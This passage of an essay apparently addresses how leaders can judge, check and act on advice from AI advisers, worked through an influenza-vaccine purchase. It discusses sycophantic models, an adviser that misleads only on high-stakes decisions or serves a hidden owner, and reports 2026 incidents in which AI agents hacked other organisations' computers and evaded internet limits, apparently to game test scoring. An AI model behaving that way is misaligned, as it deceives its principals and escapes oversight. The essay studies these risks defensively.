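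As with second opinions, the leader's staff should put the question to the adviser in neutral words and leave out her opinion. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites research in which models were more sycophantic when users made a statement than when they asked a question, and more sycophantic still when users expressed conviction. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a study in which models were more sycophantic when opinions were in the first person than in the third. Simply telling a model not to be sycophantic is unreliable, and in *SWAY* (2026) it made some models worse. These experiments measured models' answers, not whether anyone made better decisions as a result.

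Staff should also ask the opposite question in a separate session. If the adviser gives a 20 per cent chance that the virus will spread and a 70 per cent chance that it will not, the two figures add up to 90 instead of 100. Staff can repeat both questions several times to find out whether the gap comes from the wording or from random variation.

The minister should receive the advice in writing, with sources, and avoid long private conversations with the adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that conversations were much more persuasive than a single written line claiming that a particular answer was correct. But a single line is different from a memo, and it made people no better at telling true hints from false ones. A long memo could also overwhelm her with claims, as the AI systems did in the persuasion experiments. Her staff could therefore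 limit the memo to claims they have time to check, and mark the ones they have confirmed.

Before the minister decides, someone who has not talked to the AI adviser should judge the case. This person should read the confirmed facts and the strongest objections but not the transcript, because a persuasive transcript could sway the judge too. The minister should not brief the judge herself, since she may repeat the adviser's arguments without realising it. The argument for this routine is mostly inferred from how strongly conversations influence people. A drawback is that the judge may reject a good argument that the adviser could have explained.

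Finally, staff should log every question and answer, which the White House may not have done when the president consulted Grok. A log would show whether someone had kept asking until the adviser gave the answer they wanted. If an adviser recommends buying the vaccine in 20 per cent of sessions, an official who asks in five separate sessions has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one recommendation to buy.

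Staff can also use the log to tell the minister how earlier advice turned out. Without that feedback, she may not judge the adviser's reliability well. In the experiments with consistently right and consistently wrong AI systems, people who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable system 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without feedback, people followed the reliable system no more often than the unreliable one. However, participants got their feedback within minutes, and a minister may have to wait months or years to learn whether advice was right.

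Feedback may help less with value judgements, which have no correct answer to reveal. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), people saw an AI system give either good advice or poor, off-topic advice. The quality of that advice made no difference to how much the system's later advice on everyday moral dilemmas persuaded them. In another experiment, advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice without reasons. A minister who asks an AI system whether preventing influenza matters more than shortening hospital waiting lists should therefore write down her own reasons for the answer she accepts.

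### What caution costs

A routine that makes a leader harder to manipulate can also make her harder to correct. Suppose the adviser makes 100 surprising arguments, of which 80 are sound, and the leader would normally accept 56 of the sound ones and 14 of the unsound ones, or 70 per cent of each. If a routine halves both rates, she accepts 7 fewer unsound arguments but also 28 fewer sound ones. The routine is worth having only if the average harm from accepting an unsound argument is more than four times the average benefit of accepting a sound one.

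Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning also made people resist accurate or beneficial arguments. Slowing the adviser down also has a drawback. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, people's ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100.

The loss from rejecting sound arguments is likely to be greatest for superhuman advice, because its most valuable arguments may be long, unfamiliar and contrary to what the minister already believes. Routines that send a claim to be checked lead her to reject fewer sound arguments than routines that only make her more sceptical, because a check can separate sound arguments from unsound ones.

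## Whether distrust of machine advice is irrational

Routines that slow an adviser down or send its claims out for checking are based on the assumption that a leader should be suspicious of it. One argument against this suspicion is that the adviser is more reliable than the leader on the question at hand, and a rational person who wants the right answer follows the more reliable source. On this argument, refusing the adviser's advice is an error.

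Suppose an AI adviser is right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions and a minister on 70 per cent, with independent errors. They disagree on 34 per cent of questions, and the adviser is right in 27 of every 34 disagreements. If the minister always follows it, she is right 90 per cent of the time. If she overrules it in a random half of their disagreements, she is right 80 per cent of the time. Overruling it helps only if she can tell which disagreements are among the seven in every 34 where she is right.

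People seem to be bad at judging when to override an algorithm. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) cites a study of judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which nine in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. The paper's economic model offers a reason why overriding might still be rational. In the model, a worker who relies on the algorithm reveals that he has little to add, so he overrides it to look skilled, even when his own information is worse. This helps his career but makes his forecasts less accurate. A minister who always follows an AI's advice has a similar worry, since voters may think she is unnecessary.

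### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the term to mean people's reluctance to rely on algorithms that forecast better than humans do. Their five experiments had 2,367 participants. In three, participants used business students' application data to estimate how well the students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

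The model forecast more accurately than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90 to 97 per cent larger in forecasts about airlines. Yet participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, this was true even of participants who had just seen the model outperform the human.

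Losing confidence after seeing errors is not necessarily irrational, because the participants may have expected better. Their mistake was to switch to a less accurate forecaster. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

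Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found by contrast that people who had seen no errors gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave everyone the same advice of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. People moved 45 per cent of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 per cent if they thought it came from other people. In another experiment, 88 per cent of people bet on an algorithm over a stranger, and 66 per cent over themselves.

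The two results are compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found little aversion to the model before people had seen it make mistakes. But even the people who favoured the algorithm gave its advice too little weight. Someone who gets an estimate from one random stranger should generally move halfway towards it, and this advice was the average of 415 people's estimates, so it deserved more weight than that.

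Ministers may behave more like the 70 American national security professionals whom Logg and colleagues also tested. They gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, they forecast less accurately than members of the public who had the same advice. But that comparison used only three questions, and the advice on one of them was poor. It gave a 12 per cent chance that a North American or European Union government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, and one did.

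Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, suggest that attitudes depend heavily on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes patients who want a human doctor to check for skin cancer even when an AI system is more accurate, because they feel their own circumstances matter. Leaders may well prefer human advice in a crisis for the same reason.

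*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which pools 440 results on consumers, found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic experiments. However, the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis in which people rated AI advice as highly as human advice when they only had to judge it, but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. A leader might therefore rate an AI's advice highly and still hesitate to act on it.

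People also often follow bad advice. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people could consult a chatbot that researchers had secretly set to give wrong answers to some puzzles. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time. People got about 46 per cent of the puzzles right with no chatbot and 31 per cent when the chatbot was wrong. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) concludes that people have no general tendency to distrust algorithms or to defer to them, and argues that trust should match the evidence about what a system can do.

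The model that people rejected in the 2015 experiments was a formula fitted to past data. It did not serve an owner's interests, and nobody had trained it to win approval. Rejecting it was an error because it was more reliable, but it is uncertain whether a superhuman adviser would be.

### The case for heeding the adviser

The researcher Carl Shulman described what trusted AI advisers could do for governments in *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. His main example is COVID-19. He said that officials in Wuhan ignored the first unexplained illnesses, and that an AI adviser instructed to serve the Chinese government as a whole would have told them to quarantine patients and alert their superiors. Ignoring that advice would have ended their careers, in his view. Beijing might then have stopped travel out of Wuhan in November or December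 2019 and perhaps contained the virus.

If the virus had spread anyway, AI advisers would have urged rich countries to spend at least ten times as much on early vaccine production. Shulman thinks that European governments that haggled over prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. If President Trump had asked an AI adviser how to win re-election, it would have recommended challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. It would also have told him which officials and rules were causing delays.

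Little of the advice in Shulman's story is superhuman. People could work out in 2020 that an early vaccine was worth far more than it cost. The advisers mostly add credibility. Politicians fear blame for buying a vaccine that fails, and they get less credit for the lives saved by one that works. If everyone knew that a reliable adviser had recommended the purchase, a politician could cite the recommendation to defend buying the vaccine, and would look worse for ignoring it if things went wrong.

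Shulman's story assumes that credibility by imagining that testing has advanced until anyone can confirm which systems give trustworthy advice. His example is a good argument for learning to verify advisers, but a weak one for deferring to them before anyone can verify them. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, hopes that governments with trusted advisers could agree to avoid a dangerous race to build more powerful AI. He acknowledges that the advisers' advice may be too hard to validate, and that many groups will claim to build truthful AI whether or not they do.

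The argument for heeding advice holds even if the adviser is imperfect. A leader who refuses the advice still has to decide, using her own judgement or that of human advisers, who also make mistakes and have careers to protect. If the minister ignores a sound warning about influenza, people will die needlessly. She should therefore compare the adviser with whatever she would rely on instead.

### The case for distrust

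A good record cannot rule out an adviser that misleads the leader only when the stakes are high. Suppose the minister still puts the chance of this at 5 per cent, and assumes that such an adviser would always give her the wrong answer on a decision as large as the vaccine purchase. Her estimate of its reliability on that decision is then

0.95 × 90 = 85.5 per cent

which is still well above her own 70. If accuracy were all that mattered, she would need to put the chance of betrayal above 22 per cent before her own judgement became the better guide.

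This calculation understates the danger because it treats all errors as equally harmful. Some of an honest adviser's mistakes would do little harm, but an adviser working against the leader could choose the most damaging error. Even a small chance that the adviser is hostile can therefore justify refusing its advice on a decision that could ruin the country. The leader can estimate the break-even probability, above which refusing is the better choice.

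Distrust also protects against many governments failing at once. Suppose ten governments face the same yes-or-no question. If each relies on its own staff, who are wrong a quarter of the time, two or three of the ten will be wrong on average. If all ten use one AI adviser that is wrong a tenth of the time, the average falls to one. But if the staffs' errors are independent, the chance that all ten governments are wrong together is

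0.25¹⁰ ≈ 1 in a million

and with the shared adviser it is one in ten. Human staffs read the same journals, so their errors overlap as well, and the real difference is smaller than this. Even so, each government could improve its own odds by adopting the adviser while together they made a worldwide failure far more likely. When governments choose different policies, some are more likely to get it right, and the others can learn from them. The coordination that Goldhaber hopes for depends on advisers that reason in shared ways, so it would carry this risk.

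A leader's willingness to defer can make an adviser less reliable. Suppose a vaccine manufacturer would make $600 million from a government order. If the minister always follows the adviser's recommendation, secretly controlling it is worth up to $600 million to the manufacturer. If the recommendation changes her decision only one time in ten, controlling it is worth $60 million. An adviser may have earned its good record when nobody important relied on it, so nobody had much reason to corrupt it or build in a hidden loyalty. A leader who announces that she will defer to it because of that record gives people a reason to do so.

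### What the 2026 incidents show about aims

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted without authorisation during tests and training runs. Some broke into other organisations' computers, and others got round limits on their internet access. This happened at leading AI companies, which had strong reasons to prevent it. METR investigated one attack and concluded that it seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

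These incidents are evidence that training can produce systems that pursue a goal, such as a high score, by means that nobody approved. They also show that a system can break rules it has been given. For an AI adviser, the equivalent of a high score might be the leader's approval, or whatever else its training rewarded.

These incidents are weaker evidence about whether an adviser would lie. The agents were doing technical work with tools, and none was advising a government. Some incidents were partly human mistakes, because badly set up tests let systems that were told to attack practice targets reach real ones. A list of incidents also can't show how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out the times they behaved well. Nothing in these cases suggests that an agent was secretly serving a particular person.

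Such incidents could reasonably make a minister somewhat more suspicious. She might start with a 5 per cent estimate of the chance that advisers like hers would mislead her on big decisions. If she thinks the incidents are twice as likely when such advisers would mislead her, her estimate rises to about 10 per cent. If she thinks they are equally likely either way, it stays at 5.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

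Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with her own reasons when she recognises that someone else knows better. Linda Zagzebski, Arnon Keren and others defend preemptionism, the view that the authority's verdict should replace her reasons. Critics including Christoph Jäger, Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy defend the total evidence view, that she should add the verdict to her own reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute to machines and sides with the critics.

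The argument for a leader replacing her own judgement with an authority's rests on track records. If the authority is right more often than she is, mixing in her own judgement will tend to make her less accurate. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Rieger et al., 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which people working with AI did no better, on average, than the more accurate of the two working alone.

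Which view is better depends largely on whether the adviser has already taken the minister's reasons into account. Suppose the adviser gives a 20 per cent chance of sustained human spread, and the minister learns from a foreign colleague that nurses at a hospital near the border have fallen ill. She judges this three times as likely if sustained spread is coming as if it is not. If the adviser did not know about the nurses, she should multiply its odds of 1 to 4 by three, which gives about 43 per cent. If it did know, the 20 per cent already reflects the news, and raising it would count the evidence twice.

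Lange argues that three standard objections to preemptionism apply even more strongly to AI:

- An authority can overlook something that the layperson knows. An AI system's excellent record may lead people to assume that it has considered everything.
- People can get stuck trusting a corrupt authority. An AI system may shape much of what its users read, and it gives fewer signs of unreliability, such as hesitation, than a human expert does.
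- A person who gives up her own reasons may get none in return, because many AI systems return a verdict without an explanation she can use.

The second and third objections are somewhat weaker for language models, which explain themselves and can be caught in contradictions. But these models can also generate a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer, so a leader may feel that she has been given reasons when she has not.

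Lange's own rule is to defer to a system of proven reliability unless one of four conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He thinks few current systems are reliable enough, and open enough to checking, to qualify for deference. He also argues that experts who always defer to a machine may lose the ability to notice its errors. A ministry that wants its epidemiologists to be able to catch errors in five years therefore has a reason to keep them working on problems that the AI could solve better today.

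In practice, this rule is closer to preemptionism than it sounds. When none of the four conditions holds, the user defers. Some preemptionists, such as Constantin and Grundmann, also let people reject an authority when they have evidence against its credibility. The clearest remaining disagreement is over the fourth condition. The critics seem right in principle, since a leader often knows things her adviser does not, such as what another head of government told her in private. But she might invoke the condition whenever she dislikes the advice.

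As Lange suggests, the user can give an AI adviser the missing fact and ask again, which a busy human expert may not allow. If the estimate does not change, the adviser may already have taken the fact into account or may give it little weight, and staff can ask which. If the estimate changes a great deal, the adviser may only be trying to please the minister. Staff can check for this by telling a separate copy of the adviser that the nurses have tested negative for influenza, and seeing whether its estimate falls by a sensible amount. Some facts will be too secret to share, and the minister has to weigh those herself.

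### A test for distrust

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026) proposes that AI systems should earn trust partly through falsifiability. By a similar standard, distrust is sensible if the leader can name, in advance, obtainable evidence that would reduce it, and if that evidence is more likely when the adviser is trustworthy than when it is not. For example, a leader might agree to trust the adviser more if auditors of the leader's choosing inspect its training data and find no problems. This meets the standard, provided that the auditors would have a fair chance of finding a problem. Refusing to trust superhuman advice until one can follow all its reasoning does not meet it, because nobody could follow all of that reasoning.

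The test follows from the rules of probability. Before an audit, the minister's confidence in the adviser must equal the average of what it would be after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is. Suppose she is 60 per cent confident that the adviser is trustworthy, expects a 30 per cent chance that the audit will find a problem, and would drop to 20 per cent if it did. Her confidence after a clean audit must then be

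(0.6 − 0.3 × 0.2) / 0.7 = 77 per cent

If she says that a bad result would lower her trust but a good one would not raise it, she is contradicting herself.

Some people do respond to evidence of this kind. *In Praise of Computation* found that people divided about equally between a human and an algorithm, and that a significant number moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, while a significant number did not. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments, found that attempts to reduce algorithm aversion had a modest effect on average. However, people who are unmoved by one piece of information are not necessarily irrational, since they may have needed different information.

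A leader who refuses all machine advice is being sensible, at least about large decisions, if she says she would change her mind after an independent audit and two years of accurate predictions about the effects of policies. Her distrust is harder to defend for advice that her staff can check fully, such as a delivery schedule with no clashes. She should also ask whether her human advisers could meet the same standard. If their predictions have never been scored, she may be requiring more evidence for the machine's advice than for theirs.

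A leader who says that nothing would change her mind about machine advice may simply be prejudiced, but she may also have a reason unrelated to accuracy. Irlenbusch notes that resistance to AI can express a principle, such as a concern for human agency or dignity. For example, a leader who believes that voters elected her to use her own judgement could object to relying on an AI even if an audit showed that its advice was reliable. She still owes those voters an explanation of what they lose when she acts on that principle.

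A leader who refuses only unwelcome advice is harder to defend. She accepts the adviser's record as good enough whenever the adviser agrees with her, so her distrust depends on the answer rather than the adviser. Her decisions always match her first opinion, so she is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as if she had no adviser. When the adviser agrees with her, she is right 63 times out of 66, and her extra confidence is justified. But she ignores the adviser when it disagrees, and in those cases she is right only 7 times out of 34.

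Treating the two kinds of advice differently can still be reasonable. If the adviser's owner has shares in a vaccine manufacturer, a recommendation to buy its vaccine deserves more suspicion than a recommendation to wait. A claim that contradicts a lot of good evidence also needs more support than one that fits it. But these reasons apply just as strongly when the suspect advice is what the leader hoped to hear, so she should write them down before she sees the advice.

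A leader's staff can use the log of past advice to see whether she checks unwelcome recommendations more often than welcome ones. If she ordered extra checks on 18 of the last 20 unwelcome recommendations and on two of the last 20 welcome ones, she was probably using the checks to avoid answers she disliked. To prevent this, the staff can decide how much checking a question needs before the AI adviser answers it.

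## Deciding how far to act on the advice

The minister still has to decide whether to spend the $3 billion. She and her epidemiologists estimate a 2 per cent chance of sustained human spread within 12 months, while the adviser's estimate is still 20 per cent.

### The break-even probability

Suppose doses bought now would avert $30 billion of losses if the strain spreads and nothing if it does not. The break-even probability, above which buying costs less on average than not buying, is then

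3 / 30 = 10 per cent

Meteorologists use the same rule to decide when a forecast justifies protection against frost or storms. The minister does not need an exact probability, because the decision would be the same at 12 per cent as at 50 per cent. But her estimate and the adviser's are on opposite sides of the rule's threshold, so they lead to different decisions.

If she takes a weighted average and gives the adviser's figure a weight of w, she should buy when

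w × 20 + (1 − w) × 2 ≥ 10

which means that w must be at least 8/18, or 44 per cent. She can read w as the chance that the adviser is reliable on this question, if she would use its 20 per cent when it is reliable and keep her own 2 when it is not. If she thinks instead that both figures contain some truth and some error, she might average the logarithms of the odds, and the adviser would then need 68 per cent of the weight. A track record on hospital admissions can't tell her whether it deserves that much.

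The break-even point depends on how large a loss the government can bear. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, analysed repeated warnings of a rare hazard that does ten times as much damage as protection costs, the same ratio as in the vaccine case. In his example, average losses were lowest when people took precautions on 8 per cent of the occasions when no hazard came. To limit the worst losses, they had to take precautions on 23 per cent of those occasions. A small country that could not recover from a $30 billion loss might therefore buy the vaccine at a probability below 10 per cent. However, Roulston and Smith (2004) showed that if false alarms make people less willing to heed warnings, the best threshold can be higher than the simple rule implies.

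### An option that suits both estimates

The procurement officer's idea was to pay manufacturers to reserve factory capacity and order doses only if the strain begins to spread. Say the reservation costs $0.2 billion. The doses would arrive later, so they would avert only 80 per cent of the losses. That is $24 billion, or $21 billion after the government has paid for the doses. If p is the probability of spread, the average net benefits in billions of dollars are

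buying now: 30p − 3

reserving: 21p − 0.2

and doing neither is worth zero.

| Probability of spread | Buy now | Reserve capacity | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the minister) | −2.4 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | +1.9 | 0 |
| 20% (the adviser) | +3.0 | +4.0 | 0 |
| 40% | +9.0 | +8.2 | 0 |

Reserving is the best choice at any probability between about 1 and 31 per cent. The minister and the adviser can therefore agree to reserve without settling who is right, and the minister no longer has to decide whether the adviser deserves 44 per cent of the weight.

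Reserving is also $1 billion better than buying on the adviser's own forecast, yet the adviser listed only buying and waiting. Staff did not need to understand the model behind the 20 per cent figure to find this better option. They should still ask why the adviser left it out and log the answer, because it may have overlooked the option or it may favour a sale.

Governments do buy such options. In 2024 the European Commission ordered up to 665,000 doses of bird flu vaccine, with an option on 40 million more (European Commission, *Commission secures access to 665,000 doses of zoonotic influenza vaccines*, 2024). A later contract lets 17 countries buy up to 27.4 million doses once the authorities declare a pandemic (EU Reporter, *Commission offers 17 countries the possibility to purchase over 27 million influenza*, 2025). The manufacturer, CSL Seqirus (2025), says the contract requires it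 to be ready to make and deliver the doses rapidly.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a general method for finding actions that work under rival forecasts. Analysts run a plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for what the failures have in common. A water agency in southern California tested its long-range plan on 200 combinations, and the plan missed its cost goal in about 120. A revised plan kept the same first steps but added a check for shortfalls every five years, with further action once a shortfall passed a set threshold. It failed in about 30. These results are only as good as the computer model that produced them, and 30 failures in 200 runs does not mean a 15 per cent chance of failure.

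The method also shows what someone would have to believe to prefer a different option. At 20 per cent, reserving beats buying if the late doses avert more than about 63 per cent of the losses. At 2 per cent, reserving beats doing nothing if they avert more than about 43 per cent. The decision now depends on how quickly a factory can deliver, which engineers can test by ordering a trial batch.

### Matching the checks to the cost of reversal

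A minister needs less assurance for a step she can undo. Let G be what the government gains by following the advice if the adviser is loyal, and L what it loses if the adviser is working against it. Refusing is better, on average, when the chance of betrayal is above

G / (G + L)

If G is $4 billion and the government can lose at most the $0.2 billion reservation fee, she should refuse only if she thinks betrayal is more than 95 per cent likely. If the government could lose $80 billion for the same gain, the threshold would be 4.8 per cent, and she should refuse because she already puts the chance of betrayal on large decisions at 5 per cent.

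For influenza, the steps and checks might look like this:

| Step | What the government cannot get back | Checks to finish first |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve capacity | The fee | Confirm the main facts at their source and inspect the factory |
| Buy and store doses | Most of the price, if the virus changes or never spreads | Get separate second opinions, test the virus in ferrets and measure volunteers' antibodies |
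| Vaccinate the public | The health of anyone the vaccine harms | Complete a safety trial, confirm spread between people and have auditors examine the adviser |

In 1976 the United States combined these steps. A swine influenza virus had killed one soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and apparently infected up to 500 recruits. When the government's expert committee met on 10 March, nobody had found the virus spreading between people anywhere else. Most members seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not compare figures. One of them, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government would switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to stockpiling the vaccine, but he got no answer.

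Manufacturers needed a quick decision on making the vaccine because they had to buy eggs to grow it in. The decision to inject it could have waited, but David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control, put both decisions into one proposal with a two-week deadline. The pandemic never came, but some 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme in December over cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

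Holding back an irreversible step until a check is finished has a value that staff can estimate. Economists call it quasi-option value, and OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates it with a forest. A government that clears the forest for farmland cannot change its mind, while one that waits can still clear it after learning what the forest is worth. In the vaccine case, the adviser had given even odds that the virus could pass between ferrets through the air, with a 36 per cent risk of human spread if it could and 4 per cent if it could not. If the only choices were buying and doing nothing, buying at once would be worth $3 billion on the adviser's figures. Waiting for the laboratory and buying only after a positive result would be worth

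0.5 × (30 × 0.36 − 3) = $3.9 billion

so she should wait, unless the delay would reduce the losses averted by more than a sixth. The OECD chapter adds that delay gains nothing if no new information is coming, and that it can do irreversible harm of its own. A reservation reduces that harm by holding the government's place at the factory.

The minister can then release the rest of the money as early indicators come in. Suppose there are two independent indicators, each six times as likely to appear if sustained spread is coming as if it is not. If both appear, her estimate of the probability of sustained spread rises from 2 per cent to 11 and then to 42, while the adviser's rises from 20 to 60 and then to 90. Because the fee is already spent, buying is better than holding the reservation when that probability is above about 33 per cent. After one indicator, only the adviser's estimate favours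 buying. After two, both estimates do, provided that the doses would still arrive in time.

She should also decide in advance what would stop the spending. She might end it if the trial batch arrives late, if volunteers produce too few antibodies, or if the virus changes so much that the vaccine no longer matches it. Each payment should lapse unless a named official confirms that its conditions are met, because supporters of a programme that continues by default have no reason to look for bad news.

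### Combining the results of several checks

Staff can combine checks the way Goldman's novice combines expert opinions. For each new result, they multiply the odds that the claim is true by how many times as likely that result is if the claim is true than if it is false, given everything they have already counted.

Take the claim that one farm worker caught the virus from his housemate. Finding no shed work in his shift records would raise the claim's probability from 20 to 75 per cent, and a panel's verdict in its favour would, on its own, multiply the odds by 2.3. If the panel reached its verdict without the records, and its errors are unrelated to them, the two results together give a probability of about 88 per cent. If the panel accepted the claim because a debater had shown it the records, the verdict adds almost no new evidence, and the probability should stay near 75 per cent.

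Staff can list the documents, laboratories and AI models behind every check to see which checks share a source. Where two do, staff should count the stronger one in full and the other only for the evidence it adds. They should apply the same rule when advisers who share a source agree.

Evidence about the adviser belongs in a different part of the calculation from evidence about the virus. A clean audit does not make an outbreak any more likely, but it gives the minister more reason to use the adviser's forecast. If she is 60 per cent confident that the adviser is reliable, her combined estimate is

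0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 2 = 12.8 per cent

The estimate would rise to about 16 if an audit raised her confidence to 77 per cent, and fall to 5.6 if the audit lowered her confidence to 20 per cent. If she could only buy or do nothing, the bad result would change her decision. With the reservation available, neither result would, so she can pay the reservation fee without waiting for the audit. Staff should first do the checks that could change what she does next.

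### When the decision cannot wait

The hardest case is an irreversible decision that must be made before any check can finish. For example, an AI adviser might warn a head of government at 2 a.m. that a neighbouring state will attack at dawn, and recommend destroying its missile launchers first.

The leader should begin by checking the deadline, because a misaligned or captured adviser could avoid all other checks by claiming there is no time for them. People can often find out who set a deadline and what will happen when it passes, even if they cannot follow the rest of the argument. Sometimes, as in 1976, only part of the decision is urgent.

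She can then look for steps to take by dawn that would help if the warning is right and do little damage if it is wrong. She could disperse aircraft, move people into shelters, or telephone the other government. Even these carry some risk, since the neighbour may mistake them for preparations to attack.

If the only choices left are to strike or not, she should consider how rare such attacks are. Suppose an attack comes on one night in 10,000, and the adviser detects every attack but also raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. There would be about ten false alarms for every real attack, so this alarm has only about a 9 per cent chance of being real. If striking first would save 100,000 lives when an attack is coming and kill 200,000 people when it is not, striking saves lives on average only if the chance of an attack is above 67 per cent.

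A fast check independent of the adviser could change the answer. If a radar crew would see launch preparations on 90 per cent of nights before an attack and on 1 per cent of other nights, a sighting would raise the probability of an attack from 9 per cent to about 90 per cent. But if the adviser had raised the alarm from the same radar data, the leader would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

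If there is no such check, and waiting could be as disastrous as acting, no procedure will make the decision safe. She has to rely on thresholds that she and her human advisers set when they had time to think. If the country could recover from the losses caused by waiting but might not recover from those caused by acting, the default should be to wait. But the 100,000 people could die if she refuses to act on the warning.

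### Preparing for less time

Faster AI progress could make such cases more common. Rivals who also use AI advisers may act within hours instead of weeks. Advisers may also change too quickly to build up a track record. If a supplier replaces its model every four months, each model will be gone before its 12-month forecasts can be checked. Staff can run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and examine where they disagree, but this doesn't show that the new version is better at long-range forecasts.

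A government can do much of the slow work in advance:

- It can keep a log of advice and outcomes, especially predictions about the effects of policies, and a bank of unpublished seed questions for testing each new version.
- It can give auditors security clearance and contractual access before a crisis, and have them examine the adviser on a regular schedule.
- It can agree which checks each kind of decision requires, who may waive them, and what happens if they are unfinished at the deadline. Officials can rehearse this with invented emergencies, including some in which the adviser is wrong.
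- It can buy options early. The European vaccine contract followed an earlier reservation agreement from 2019, so officials did not have to begin negotiating when a new strain appeared.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that once AI systems do most research and development, anyone with enough computing power could quickly build good tools for finding out what is true. It would be harder to get people to trust the right tools, and to make sure the tools are accurate on questions where accuracy is difficult to check. Forethought also worries that people could come to trust an early tool that does not deserve it, and that the tool could keep their trust by recommending itself over its rivals. It suggests starting now to collect data that takes human time to gather, such as examples of wise decisions, and to build audit trails that outsiders can inspect.

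Goldhaber hopes that trusted AI advisers could help governments avoid a dangerous AI race. In *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, he notes that this could fail if developers train warnings about AI development out of their models, or if some governments listen to a cautious adviser while others follow a reckless one. In the second case, a government with a cautious adviser would have little reason to stop alone if it expected its rivals to continue.

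Forethought is probably right about forecasting, where a good tool can earn trust through results that anyone can check. For superhuman advice on strategy, its two hard parts are difficult to separate, because people cannot choose the right system to trust until someone can identify it. Persuading governments to adopt advisers before then could leave them relying on the wrong one. Forethought replies that some tool will get the early advantage anyway, so people who worry about misplaced trust should not leave the field to others. A government can use an early adviser and protect itself by keeping a second supplier, owning its own logs, and having its staff regularly practise making decisions without either system.
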